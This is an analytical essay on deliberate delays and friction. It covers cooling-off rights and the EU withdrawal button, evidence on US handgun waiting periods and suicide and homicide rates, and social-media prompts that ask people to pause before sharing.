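Sven Hoeppner takes this further in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, arguing that the right gives sellers a reason to make buyers feel committed until after the cooling-off period ends. A salesman can use surprise, a small favour or a concession that the buyer feels she should return. Once she has signed, her wish to be consistent and the effort of cancelling reinforce each other. Hoeppner therefore predicts that too many people will sign doorstep contracts and too few will cancel.

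This is a prediction from behavioural research, and the Victorian interviews fit only part of it. Sales staff at one telecommunications company had been using the cooling-off period as a "carrot", telling customers they could always change their minds. This may well have persuaded more people to sign, but 20% of customers then cancelled. The rate fell to 5% when the company told staff to stop. So not all the customers who signed because they could back out became committed, though some may have kept a service they would otherwise have turned down at the door.

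Inertia is a simpler reason that buyers don't cancel. They expect to have time next week, but then they are busy. Sellers can also discourage cancellation by talking to buyers who attempt it. Some introduction agencies in Victoria, Australia, phoned clients who tried to cancel, and one agent said that only a third of those clients went on to do so.

Many people don't know they have a right to withdraw. A third of the Victorians who had bought something with a cooling-off period were unaware of it at the time of purchase. Others thought the cooling-off period was a trial period, or that it covered houses bought at auction.

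### A button for cancelling

Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell to EU consumers through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function. It is meant to address the difficulty of withdrawing, since consumers often had to search for forms, write emails or find their way through customer support, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes a two-step process that starts with a clearly labelled button. Internet and Technology Law's *Key Consumer Protection Update in Europe* suggests "withdraw from contract here" as the label.

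The law that introduced the withdrawal button mainly concerns financial services, but the button is required for online sales generally where the buyer has a right to withdraw. Businesses outside the EU must also provide it if they target EU consumers. Contracts for bespoke or perishable goods and certain hotel bookings are exempt, according to Mondaq's *EU introduces mandatory withdrawal button for online consumer contracts*.

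Each member state has to write the rule into its own law. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) reports that all have done so, but Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before the deadline that Belgium had not yet published its draft. Anyone selling there should check the Belgian text.

The button should help with inertia and ignorance of the right, because it is easy to use and the buyer can see it. It does not address the effect of ownership or the wish to be consistent. If few buyers use it over the next few years, either they are satisfied with their purchases or ownership and consistency discourage withdrawal more than the paperwork did.

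### Could an unused right still protect people?

Cancellations could be rare because the right to cancel has already deterred sellers from misconduct. The economist Fred McChesney raised this possibility in 1984, though he thought it equally possible that misconduct had never been much of a problem. Sovern finds the deterrence explanation implausible, since unscrupulous sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens.

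A small calculation makes his point clearer. Suppose a seller earns m on each sale that stands and loses k on each one the buyer cancels, and call the share of pressured buyers who cancel r. Pressing one more person into signing pays as long as

(1 − r) × m > r × k,

which is the same as r < m / (m + k). If a sale earns $300 and a cancellation wastes $100 of the salesman's time, pressure pays until 75% of pressured buyers cancel. If only 2% cancel, a cancellation would have to cost the seller 49 times what a sale earns. It usually costs much less, because sellers can hold back the goods until the period ends.

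However, r is the cancellation rate among pressured buyers, and Sovern's survey measured the rate among all buyers. If a contractor pressures 2 of every 100 customers and both cancel, his overall rate is 2% and the pressure earns him nothing. His overall rate would also be 2% if he pressured all 100 and only 2 cancelled, so the survey can't distinguish the two cases.

The case of one Victorian trader suggests that a right can hurt a hard seller if people know about it. The company sold "wealth education" packages for $3,000 to $6,000 at free seminars, which the cooling-off law generally didn't cover. The one time it promoted its money-back guarantee, about 70% of buyers asked for a refund. It stopped promoting the guarantee and kept running the seminars. If a seller can keep a right quiet, doing so is easier than becoming honest, so any deterrent effect depends on buyers being told about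 the right.

Sovern suggests testing whether the right helps against hard selling by asking people in US states with and without a right to cancel telephone sales how often they regretted a purchase. The 1981 consumer survey made a similar comparison and found that 76.6% of buyers in states with such laws were very satisfied, compared with 69.6% elsewhere. It is hard to credit the law for the difference, because the samples were small and buyers in states without the law were slightly more likely to think they had the right. Tracking regret and complaints in a state that changes its law and in a similar one that doesn't would be more convincing. Researchers could also send trained shoppers to see whether sales pitches get gentler. If the right deters hard selling, pressure and regret should fall even though cancellations stay rare.

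A weak right to withdraw can help a seller deflect blame. When the predatory lender First Alliance was sued over a loan, it defended itself in the media by pointing out that the borrower had had two chances to cancel.

### A second yes or a later no

Another approach is to make the sale lapse unless the buyer confirms it. Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia compared the two approaches in an online survey of 759 consumers. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. He proposes that a contract signed at home take effect only if the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it.

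His article doesn't give the results for each group, so it is hard to say how much better confirming worked. An online survey also has no salesman in the living room and probably little at stake, which could make people either less attached to their choice or less inclined to bother changing it. The experiment is good evidence that people let a choice stand when they would have to act to reverse it, but weaker evidence about how many unwanted window purchases would be prevented by requiring buyers to confirm.

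The idea predates the experiment, since in 1970 the National Consumer Law Center drafted a model law under which a buyer owed nothing on a sale made away from the seller's premises until she affirmed it in writing. Hoeppner also wants the law to presume withdrawal instead of consent. He compares this to German law on minors, whose contracts generally need a legal representative's consent. In a doorstep sale, the buyer would fill that role herself by deciding later whether to agree.

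Requiring buyers to confirm a purchase, instead of giving them a right to cancel it, shifts the losses caused by inaction from buyers who regret the purchase to buyers who still want it. Suppose that half of all buyers do nothing, whatever they want, and that 20 in every 100 regret their purchase. With a right to cancel, 10 of them are stuck, and if each loses $2,000, the total loss is $20,000. If buyers must confirm instead, 40 of the 80 happy buyers lose their order, and if sorting this out costs each of them $100 worth of trouble, the total is $4,000. But if only 2 in 100 regret the purchase, the right to cancel leaves one buyer stuck, at a loss of $2,000, while required confirmation costs 49 happy buyers a total of $4,900. Confirmation therefore suits sales that people often regret and that are expensive to undo. Keen buyers would probably forget less often than this assumes, which strengthens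 the case for confirmation.

Buyers who are happy with their purchase can resent a delay meant to help them. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA), an American law of 1974, made house buyers wait at least twelve days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. A crowd of buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later shortened the wait.

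Contact from the seller before the buyer confirms also matters. Around 30% of Harrison's participants responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. They may have forgotten, or found it hard to say no to a direct request. Harrison would prevent sellers from contacting buyers during the period, which would remove the pressure but also the reminder. A neutral reminder from someone who doesn't profit from the answer could help people who forgot.

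Asking buyers to confirm a choice a second time can be meaningless if the seller controls how they are asked. The law in Victoria, Australia, let used-car buyers waive their three-day cooling-off period, and some dealers got waivers on 30% to 40% of sales. They usually brought up the waiver only when the buyer arrived to collect the car, and buyers tended to sign because they wanted to drive it home.

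## A waiting period before buying a gun

Waiting-period laws put the delay before the buyer takes the gun home, because a shooting can't be undone the way a contract for new windows can be cancelled. In American states with these laws, the buyer chooses and pays for a handgun, and the shop keeps it for a fixed time, typically between two and seven days. Anyone who may legally own the gun can then collect it.

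The best-known American waiting period was meant to give police time for background checks. The Brady law, which took effect in February 1994, made handgun buyers in many states wait up to five business days while local police checked their records. It was named after James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, who was permanently disabled in a 1981 attempt on Reagan's life. In 1992, 23 states and Washington, D.C., already had waits of their own, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025). A computerised instant check replaced the federal wait in November 1998, and many states then dropped the delay because the checks no longer required it. A wait for a background check slows everyone in order to enforce a ban on a few, so it isn't quite deliberate friction in the sense used here. But buyers still had to go home without the gun, so researchers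 can use these waits to study cooling off.

### How a few days could save a life

Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and a delay gives people time to change their minds, as ICPSR, a social science data archive, explains in *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). The argument for waiting periods also depends on how deadly guns are. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun end in death, compared with 4% of attempts without one, according to *Waiting Periods*, a page from the gun control group Everytown.

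Suppose a delay keeps 100 people from using a gun, and all of them attempt suicide some other way. On those figures, about 4 would die instead of 90. The real gap is probably smaller, because people who set out to buy a gun may be more determined than the average person who attempts suicide. But a waiting period could save lives even if everyone it delayed still attempted suicide.

Waiting periods might prevent some homicides by giving anger time to fade. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, cite a study that found 10% more domestic violence after the local American football team lost a game it was expected to win. If anger that arises so easily also fades quickly, a man who tries to buy a gun on Sunday night may not want to use it by Thursday. They add that a delay might outlast his opportunity to use the gun, or deter buyers whose bad motive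 is temporary.

A waiting period matters for a fairly small group of people. It does little for somebody who already has a gun at home, or who gets one from a friend or a thief. The delay also has to last longer than the crisis. Medical Xpress (2018), reporting on a study of purchase delays, notes that people tend to plan mass shootings for longer than other killings, so a few days may make little difference to mass shootings.

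### Comparing states before and after a law

Researchers can't randomly assign gun laws to states, and states with waiting periods are hard to compare with states without them because they differ in many other ways. RAND (2026), a research organisation that spent a decade reviewing gun policy studies, reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. A state with few guns might have both a waiting period and few gun suicides without one causing the other.

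The usual solution is to look at changes. Suppose a state has 10 gun suicides per 100,000 people, adopts a waiting period, and has 9.5 a few years later. Over the same years the rate in states that didn't change their laws rises from 8 to 8.5. The first state fell by 0.5 when it might have been expected to rise by 0.5, so researchers credit the law with preventing one death per 100,000. This is called a difference-in-differences comparison. Luca and colleagues did it for all states at once with an equation:

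ln(r) = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + ε

Here r is the death rate in a given state and year, α captures permanent differences between states, and λ captures changes that affected every state that year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if not, B does the same for background checks, X covers factors such as poverty and alcohol consumption, and ε is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is β. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the rate, a β of −0.186 means the death rate was e^−0.186 = 0.83 times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 17%.

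The method assumes that, without the law, the two groups of states would have changed in parallel. If gun suicides in the first state had already been falling for ten years, researchers could credit the waiting period with a decline that would have happened anyway. They can check whether the groups changed in parallel before the law, and they can allow each state its own long-term trend, but allowing for trends may hide part of a real effect that builds up slowly.

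### Homicide

Luca and colleagues collected every change in state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states, counting D.C., had a waiting period at some point. They found that the waits cut gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides without guns didn't change significantly, so killers didn't seem to switch weapons. On these figures, waiting periods were preventing roughly 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 states that had them in 2014, and waiting periods in the other states could have prevented 910 more.

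States may time their own laws in response to violence, so Luca and colleagues also used the Brady Act, which imposed a wait on states that hadn't chosen one. An earlier study by Ludwig and Cook had also used the Act, but it counted some states as newly affected although they already had a waiting period or used instant checks. Luca and colleagues corrected the list for 16 states and found that the Act created new waits in only 19. Between 1990 and 1998, gun homicides in those states fell by 17% relative to the others, the same as in the longer study.

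The match is less impressive than it looks because the Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait, and the estimate depends on separating the two. Without a term for background checks, the estimated fall in gun homicides was about 10% and not statistically significant. Adding the term raised it to about 16%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a handful of states, such as Colorado and Utah, that got the checks without the wait.

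The longer study holds up better, although not perfectly. When Luca and colleagues gave each state its own trend and included all their other controls, the fall in gun homicides shrank to about 12% but remained significant. Gun homicides were already about 4% lower two years before each law and 7% lower one year before, then 16% lower the year after. The two earlier figures are well within the range of chance, and the authors conclude that the effect starts with the law, but a sceptic could see a decline that was already under way.

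Griffin Edwards and three other researchers reached a different conclusion about homicide in a 2018 study in *The Economic Journal*. Using data from 1990 to 2013, they found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides with no rise in other suicides, but they found no consistent evidence of fewer homicides, Medical Xpress reported. They hadn't expected homicides to fall, reasoning that many killers get guns through theft or private connections, which a delay at the shop doesn't affect (quoted in Guns & Ammo, a magazine for gun owners, 2020).

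This makes it hard to believe that waiting alone could cut gun homicides by 17%. If half of killers got their guns somewhere other than a shop, the wait would have to prevent 34% of the killings by people who bought from one. That group includes people who had owned the gun for years, so the share would have to be higher still among recent buyers.

The years covered can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Brady test falls within the period that Edwards and his colleagues studied. How each study defines a waiting period could matter more. Luca and colleagues include permit systems that delay a purchase, and a permit may also screen out dangerous buyers. However, they still found a fall in gun homicides when they added a separate term for permits. Violence also changed a great deal in the 1990s, and at different speeds in different places. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they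 can't control for changes in policing and drug use, which plausibly affect homicide more than suicide. Waiting periods may reduce homicide, but the estimated fall of 17% is too uncertain to plan around.

### Suicide and other methods

For suicide, the main question is whether people who can't get a gun at once die in some other way. Luca and colleagues found 7–11% fewer gun suicides with waiting periods from 1970 to 2014, and 6% fewer in the Brady test. But when they allowed for each state's own trend along with their other controls, the reduction disappeared, and waiting periods were associated with about 5% more suicides without guns and no fall in total suicides. Their evidence is weaker for suicide than for homicide, the opposite of what Edwards and his colleagues found.

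Grace Arnold and Mitchell Priestley (2025) compared counties from 1991 to 2019 using both changes in state law and the distance to the nearest state without a waiting period, and controlled for other gun laws. ICPSR's summary reports that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Guns account for a little more than half of American suicides, so if nobody switched to another method, a 5% fall in gun suicides should reduce the total by slightly more than 2.5%. A fall of 2% suggests that few people switched, although rounding could hide some switching.

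The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Closer to the border, people could more easily get a gun without the delay. ICPSR concludes that a national or regional waiting period would work better than a patchwork, and the same concern applies to an AI company that adds friction when its rivals don't. The border result also makes it more plausible that the delay itself causes the effect. If the cause were instead better mental health services in states with waiting periods, people near the border should benefit too. Counties near a border could differ from others in ways that affect suicide, but it is hard to see why the difference would depend on the neighbouring state's gun law.

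*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), a working paper covering 1959 to 2019, has the largest estimates. It used counties that never had a waiting period, or didn't have one yet, to predict what would have happened in the adopting counties without the law. Gun suicides were 12% lower than predicted, or 0.92 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Suicides by other methods rose by only 0.6%. In states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides were 4.5% higher afterwards.

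They report that waiting periods prevent approximately 3,000 deaths a year, a benefit they value at $41 billion. Multiplying 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people by the US population of about 330 million gives this number of deaths. But most states don't have a waiting period, so the figure is closer to what a national waiting period would prevent than to what existing ones prevent. If Arnold and Priestley's 5% is right instead, the same arithmetic gives roughly 1,300 deaths a year.

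The results for particular groups can't be right as stated. The paper reports that waiting periods prevented 14.4 gun suicides per 100,000 white people. If white people made up only half of the population, this alone would reduce the overall rate by more than 7, not by the reported 0.92. For people aged 55 and over, the reported fall is 25 per 100,000, which equals that group's average rate in the data. That estimate isn't statistically significant, which the abstract doesn't mention. The paper does advise caution about the large figures for these groups. Two other results are hard to explain by a delay in buying a gun, and suggest that something besides the wait was changing. Suicides without guns fell among men, white people and older adults after states adopted waiting periods, and rose by 12.6% overall after repeal.

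An earlier draft shows how much the results depend on method. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hadah and Compta (2021) used the same kinds of comparison counties but a different statistical method and a slightly different sample. Gun suicides fell by about 7%, which was not statistically significant, and did not rise after repeal. When states adopted a wait, gun suicides fell by 0.47 per 100,000 and suicides by other methods rose by 0.40, so at face value nearly everyone had switched methods. Because the rise wasn't statistically significant either, Hadah and Compta took it as confirmation that people did not turn to other methods. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no rise, and someone who read only the 2026 abstract would not know how open the question had been nine months earlier.

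| Study | Years | Gun suicides | Suicides by other methods | Homicides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | 7–11% fewer, but no clear fall with state trends and full controls | Unclear; about 5% more with state trends | 17% fewer with guns |
| Edwards and others | 1990–2013 | Fewer | No rise | No consistent effect |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | 5% fewer | Probably little change, since all suicides fell 2% | Not their question |
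| Hadah and Compta, August 2025 | 1959–2019 | 7% fewer, not significant | 0.40 more per 100,000, not significant | Not their question |
| Hadah and colleagues, May 2026 | 1959–2019 | 12% fewer | 0.6% more | Not their question |

Researchers also disagree about whom a waiting period protects. Hadah and colleagues report their largest effects among people over 55, but they also cite Donohue, Cai and Ravi, who found the benefit concentrated among younger people. The second result fits the mechanism better, because young adults have had less time to acquire a gun.

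An April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* is in line with the higher estimates. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* reported significantly lower gun suicide rates in states that had enacted gun control laws. According to *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026), the rate was 13% lower with waiting periods, 7% lower with handgun permits and 9% lower with licences for concealed carry. States with all three had a rate 25% lower than states with none.

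States often pass several gun laws together, so it is hard to separate their effects. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law, including waiting periods, on deaths from 1979 to 2019. The effects of single laws were mostly small and uncertain. A much more certain result was that moving from the most permissive set of laws to the most restrictive reduced gun deaths by an estimated 20%. However, RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns against scoring states on one broad index, since this hides how differently the laws work. For somebody deciding on a waiting period alone, a reduction in gun suicides of around 5% is a sensible planning figure, because it fits most of the studies and comes from the study design that best isolates the effect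 of the delay.

### RAND's rating

In January 2026, RAND published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, which draws on 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. RAND gave its highest rating, "supportive", to laws that require people to store guns where children can't get them.

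"Moderate" describes how many good studies found an effect in the same direction. The Trace (2020), a news site that covers guns, explained that in RAND's 2020 edition the word meant at least two studies supported a finding and none contradicted it. A law with a tiny effect could therefore get the rating, and one with a large effect might not if only one team had studied it.

This may explain why RAND is more confident about the effect of waiting periods on total homicide than on gun homicide, even though a waiting period should reduce the total only by reducing gun homicide. The two ratings most likely differ because they rest on different sets of studies. This also helps to reconcile the rating with the disagreement over homicide, since a study that finds no consistent effect, like the one by Edwards and his colleagues, doesn't necessarily contradict one that finds a fall.

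RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported moderate evidence for the effects of waiting periods on gun suicides and total homicides. Six more years of research have neither raised that rating to the top category nor overturned it.

### Who bears the cost

For most buyers, a waiting period means a second trip to the shop. Someone buying a shotgun for next month's hunting season loses little else. Luca and colleagues cite polling in which most Americans, including most gun owners, supported waiting periods. Because the wait can prevent a death, it can satisfy the break-even rule even if it changes the outcome for only a tiny share of buyers.

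The serious drawback of a waiting period is that it delays people who need a gun for protection now. If a woman's former partner threatens her on Monday and she has to wait until the following Monday for a handgun, she goes without it on the days she wants it most. How often this happens, and how often the gun would have helped, is largely unknown. Napoletano notes that RAND found major gaps in the research on defensive gun use. A gun bought in fear also poses a risk because it stays in the house after the fear has gone. A meta-analysis that Hadah and colleagues cite found that people with access to a gun had roughly three times the odds of suicide, although some of that difference may reflect who chooses to own one.

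The Brady Act let a buyer skip the five-day wait if the local police chief stated in writing that she needed a handgun because of a threat to her life or to someone in her household. The buyer's own word wasn't enough, so a person in a crisis couldn't avoid the wait just by claiming to be in danger. But the exemption only works if the police answer quickly, and some people in danger have good reasons not to go to them. A state that relies on this exemption should at least find out how long the police take to provide the statements.

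People who already own a gun are the other obvious group to exempt. If someone has a working handgun at home, making him wait for a second one can't do much to stop him harming himself. Hadah and colleagues suggest that the wait might still help if he wants a particular new gun during a crisis, but this seems a weak reason to delay every collector. New Mexico's seven-day law exempts people with a licence to carry a concealed handgun, a rough way to identify existing owners who have already passed a check. Exempting all owners would be harder because shops would need proof of ownership, and some gun owners object to any record that could provide it.

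Exempting certain sellers does more damage than exempting certain buyers. A wait that covers licensed shops but not private sales lets a buyer in a crisis get a gun in his own town without waiting, much as a buyer near the state border can by crossing into a state that has no wait. Lawmakers who want to burden fewer people should exempt buyers for whom the wait is pointless or dangerous, and exempt as few sellers as possible.

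### Delay as a burden on a right

Opponents also argue that waiting periods violate the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Since its 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Supreme Court has required governments to show that a gun law is consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Judges are not supposed to weigh the lives a law saves against the burden it imposes. Most of the evidence above is therefore irrelevant in court, and judges could strike down a waiting period that saves many lives if it lacks a historical precedent.

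In August 2025 a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico, Colorado and four other states, decided two to one that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violates the Second Amendment. The majority reasoned that a right to keep a gun means little without a right to acquire one, and found no historical tradition of making buyers cool off. The dissenting judge saw the wait as a condition on commercial sales, a kind of regulation that the Supreme Court has described as presumptively lawful. A federal judge blocked Maine's 72-hour wait in February 2025, and the state appealed.

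Both rulings were preliminary. The courts were deciding whether to suspend the laws while the cases went on, and higher courts can reverse such decisions. Anyone drafting a waiting period should check the current status of both cases.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether to judge a delay by its length or by what the buyer loses during it. Supporters point out that the buyer gets the gun in the end, and that a background check can also take days. Opponents reply that a check assesses the particular buyer, whereas a cooling-off period continues even after the buyer has passed. They have a point, because the wait treats everyone as possibly dangerous in order to slow a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. For a hunter planning ahead, seven days is only a delay, since he knows when it ends and will still want the gun then. For a woman threatened on Monday, it may amount to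 a refusal, so a law with a fast and reliable exemption for her is easier to defend, whether or not a court requires one.

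## Prompts that ask people to think before they share

A gun waiting period lasts for days, while a sharing prompt holds somebody up for a second or two. Sharing prompts spread across social media from about 2019, mostly to slow abuse and false news. They work like this:

1. The person taps "share", "retweet" or "reply".
2. The app holds the post back and shows a message. Some apps show it to everyone, and others only when software or fact-checkers have flagged the content.
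3. The person reads the message or ignores it.
4. The person goes ahead, changes the post or cancels it. Nobody else sees anything until then.

Suppose a woman is about to share a headline claiming that the council will close the town's library. A prompt might lead her to decide not to share it, or to open the article, find that only one small branch is closing, and share the story with a comment that says so. Both outcomes slow the spread of the false claim, but you can't distinguish them by counting shares.

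Suppose 1,000 people are each about to share a post, and 200 of the posts are false. If a prompt makes a random tenth of them decide not to share, 180 false posts and 720 true ones remain, so a fifth of what people share is still false. If the prompt instead leads 20 of the people with false posts to share something true, there are 180 false posts and 820 true ones. Both outcomes remove 20 false posts, but the first also removes 80 true ones.

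### Reading before retweeting

In June 2020 Twitter began asking some Android users whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it (Wagner, 2020, *Read before you RT*). The prompt began "Headlines don't tell the full story", according to Search Engine Journal. It uses the delay to offer missing information, which users can open with one tap.

Twitter announced the results in September in a few tweets, which Neowin (2020) reproduced. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it. These are the company's own figures, and the tweets included no sample size or starting rate. A rise of 33% could mean 4 people in 100 now open the article instead of 3, or 80 instead of 60. Opening an article also isn't the same as reading it. Twitter added that some people decided not to retweet after opening the article, but didn't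 say how many, so the figures don't separate this effect from the increase in opening articles.

### A prompt before an insult

Twitter's test of a prompt before offensive replies is much better documented. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, ran it for six weeks from February 2021. All three worked for Twitter at the time and the company paid for the research, but they assigned users to groups at random and published detailed results.

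Software scored English replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The first time each of 219,052 users wrote a reply above a set score, the researchers randomly assigned them to see the prompt or not. The prompt showed users their reply and let them send, edit or delete it. Before the test, the researchers had people review 1,929 replies that the software had flagged. A majority of reviewers called 95% of them toxic, so by that measure the prompt needlessly slowed about one person in twenty.

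People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 3 more offensive and 60 equally offensive. Those 60 included 23 with no real change and 18 in which the writer had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. So about 8% of prompted replies became milder, in addition to the 9% that people cancelled.

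Over the six weeks, users who saw the prompt sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 sent by users who didn't see it. Their total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt didn't discourage people from replying.

The fall of 0.4 offensive replies per person looks small given that people cancelled or edited 31% of the prompted replies. One reason is that most edits made no difference. Another is that most offensive replies never triggered a prompt, probably because Twitter showed each user no more than two a day. People in the comparison group sent 6.2 offensive replies each, but wrote only about 2.1 that would have qualified for a prompt. Measured against those 2.1 replies, the fall is nearer 20%. It took roughly five prompts to prevent one offensive reply, which seems worthwhile when each prompt takes a few seconds.

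The prompt also had some effect on people who never saw it. Of the replies that other users sent to the flagged tweets, 2.9% were offensive when the tweet's author had seen a prompt, compared with 3.1% when the author had not.

Katsaros and colleagues expected people to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they thought a pause would prevent posts that people later regret. Deletions didn't change, but this is weak evidence about regret. On average, users deleted about 18 tweets during the test, while the prompt led them to cancel fewer than 0.2, an effect too small to detect amid the ordinary variation between users.

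### What happens by the fifth prompt

People paid most attention to the first prompt, cancelling 11% of replies. With each further prompt, they cancelled a smaller share and sent a larger share unchanged. The pattern held within groups of users who wrote the same number of flagged replies, so it wasn't just because the rudest people saw the most prompts.

Habituation is the obvious explanation, but Katsaros and colleagues suggest another that may account for part of the decline. Somebody who has seen the prompt before may already hold back the replies she would have cancelled, leaving only those she means to send. The counts fit this partly. Of those who saw prompts, 4.3% fewer went on to write a second flagged reply than in the comparison group, and 12.9% fewer reached a fifth. (The paper's discussion puts the second figure at 20%, but the counts in its table give 12.9%.)

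The test shows that a prompt can become less effective each time a user sees it and still reduce the total. It lasted only six weeks, and 63% of the users wrote just one flagged reply in that time, so it doesn't show how someone would respond to seeing a prompt every day for a year.

### TikTok's unverified videos

TikTok removes videos that fact-checkers find to be false and applies a prompt to those they could not confirm or rule out. From February 2021, a banner warned viewers about an unverified video, and anyone who tried to share it had to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". Gina Hernandez, a TikTok product manager, reported that in the company's test viewers shared such videos at a 24% lower rate and liked them 7% less.

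Irrational Labs, the consultancy that helped design the feature, says in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* that it measured the 24% against a control group. Irrational Labs and TikTok both have an interest in a good result, and neither company's announcement gave the number of viewers or the length of the test. The firm's founder, Kristen Berman, told Gizmodo that misinformation often puts people in an emotional "hot state" and that the question interrupts it.

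The result doesn't prove her explanation. A Northeastern University guide to TikTok's policies describes the "cancel" button as red and the "share anyway" button as transparent, so the design also steered people who weren't thinking. The banner must have contributed too, because likes fell even though viewers saw no prompt before liking a video. Some unverified videos turn out to be true, so a 24% fall in sharing them doesn't mean that misinformation fell by 24%.

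### The click and the message

*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a prompt's message from that of the extra click. During the 2022 midterm campaign, 3,501 American Twitter users each saw four political tweets, two true and two false, and could then retweet one of them from their own account. Before that decision, some participants had to click an extra time to confirm, and others got a warning, an offer of a fact-check or a request to rate the tweets.

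| Before deciding whether to share | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 28% | 30% |
| An extra click to confirm | 24% | No effect |
| A warning that a lot of false news is circulating | 17% | 38% |
| Notice that fact-checkers had reviewed the false tweets, with a link | 14% | 22% |
| A request to rate each tweet's accuracy and political leaning | 14% | No effect |

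The click alone had little effect. If the five groups had about 700 people each, a difference of 3.6 percentage points could easily be chance. Asking people to rate the tweets halved the sharing of false ones and did not affect the sharing of true ones. Lisa Fazio's 2020 experiment used a similar task, in which people had to explain why a headline was true or false before saying whether they would share it. Guriev and colleagues count her study among those with convincing evidence that such measures reduce the sharing of false news.

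The warning also led more people to share true tweets, but this effect may be smaller outside the experiment. Participants could share only one of the four tweets, so anyone who gave up a false one had an obvious replacement on the same screen. On an ordinary feed, someone who decides against sharing a false story may scroll on without sharing anything else.

Guriev and colleagues then fitted a model of why people share, and found that the warning worked mainly by making participants care more about their reputation for passing on accurate news. Hardly any of the effect came from participants changing their minds about what was true. This result depends on the model's assumptions that people share to persuade others, to signal their politics and to look well informed, but it is consistent with the warning, which contained no information about any particular tweet.

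A warning of this kind should help less when people can't tell what is true, however long they think. A 2026 column, *Fighting misinformation with truth*, describes a later experiment with 10,000 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. Prompting people to think before sharing could again work better than fact-checks. But participants often struggled to tell true from false, and the measures worked much better when people also saw uncontroversial news that they could recognise as true. *Motivations to share true and false information online*, a registration that appears to belong to the same experiment, gives its planned dates as 1 to 23 October 2024, which is too short a period to show whether the effect would fade.

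### Accuracy prompts outside the survey

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true, without telling them whether it is. It is based on the idea that people care about accuracy but aren't thinking about it when they share. Ceylan and Wood (2026) report that users rate sharing accurate information as more important than supporting their own political views or attracting attention, though people who care more about attention may not admit it to a researcher.

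Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues have done much of the research on these prompts. In a 2021 study in *Nature*, they sent Twitter users a private message asking them to rate the accuracy of a single headline, and the users then shared news from better sources. In 2022 Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 accuracy-prompt experiments with more than 20,000 participants. On average, sharing of false headlines fell by about 10% relative to the control group, and sharing of true ones rose slightly. In later experiments, the prompts worked in 16 countries, with some differences between countries.

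The effects are smaller in settings closer to real use. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* tried out 40 combinations of measures, then tested the best ones in a second round. Asking people to consider accuracy reduced the sharing of COVID-19 misinformation by 4.9%, with a range of uncertainty from almost nothing to about twice that. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles had no effect.

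The largest trial, reported in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), tested accuracy prompts as ads among 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, those shown the ad were 2.6% less likely to share any in the next hour, so for every 1,000 who would otherwise have done so, 974 still did. On Twitter, active users who had shared misinformation before saw three ads a day for more than a week and became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content.

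The Twitter result is some evidence against rapid habituation, since twenty or more ads still had an effect over the whole period, but it doesn't show whether the last ad worked as well as the first. Many people scroll past an ad in their feed, whereas a sharing prompt appears just as they press the button. A designer might therefore hope for a fall of more than 3% from a prompt, but shouldn't expect the 40% fall that the warning produced in the experiment by Guriev and colleagues.

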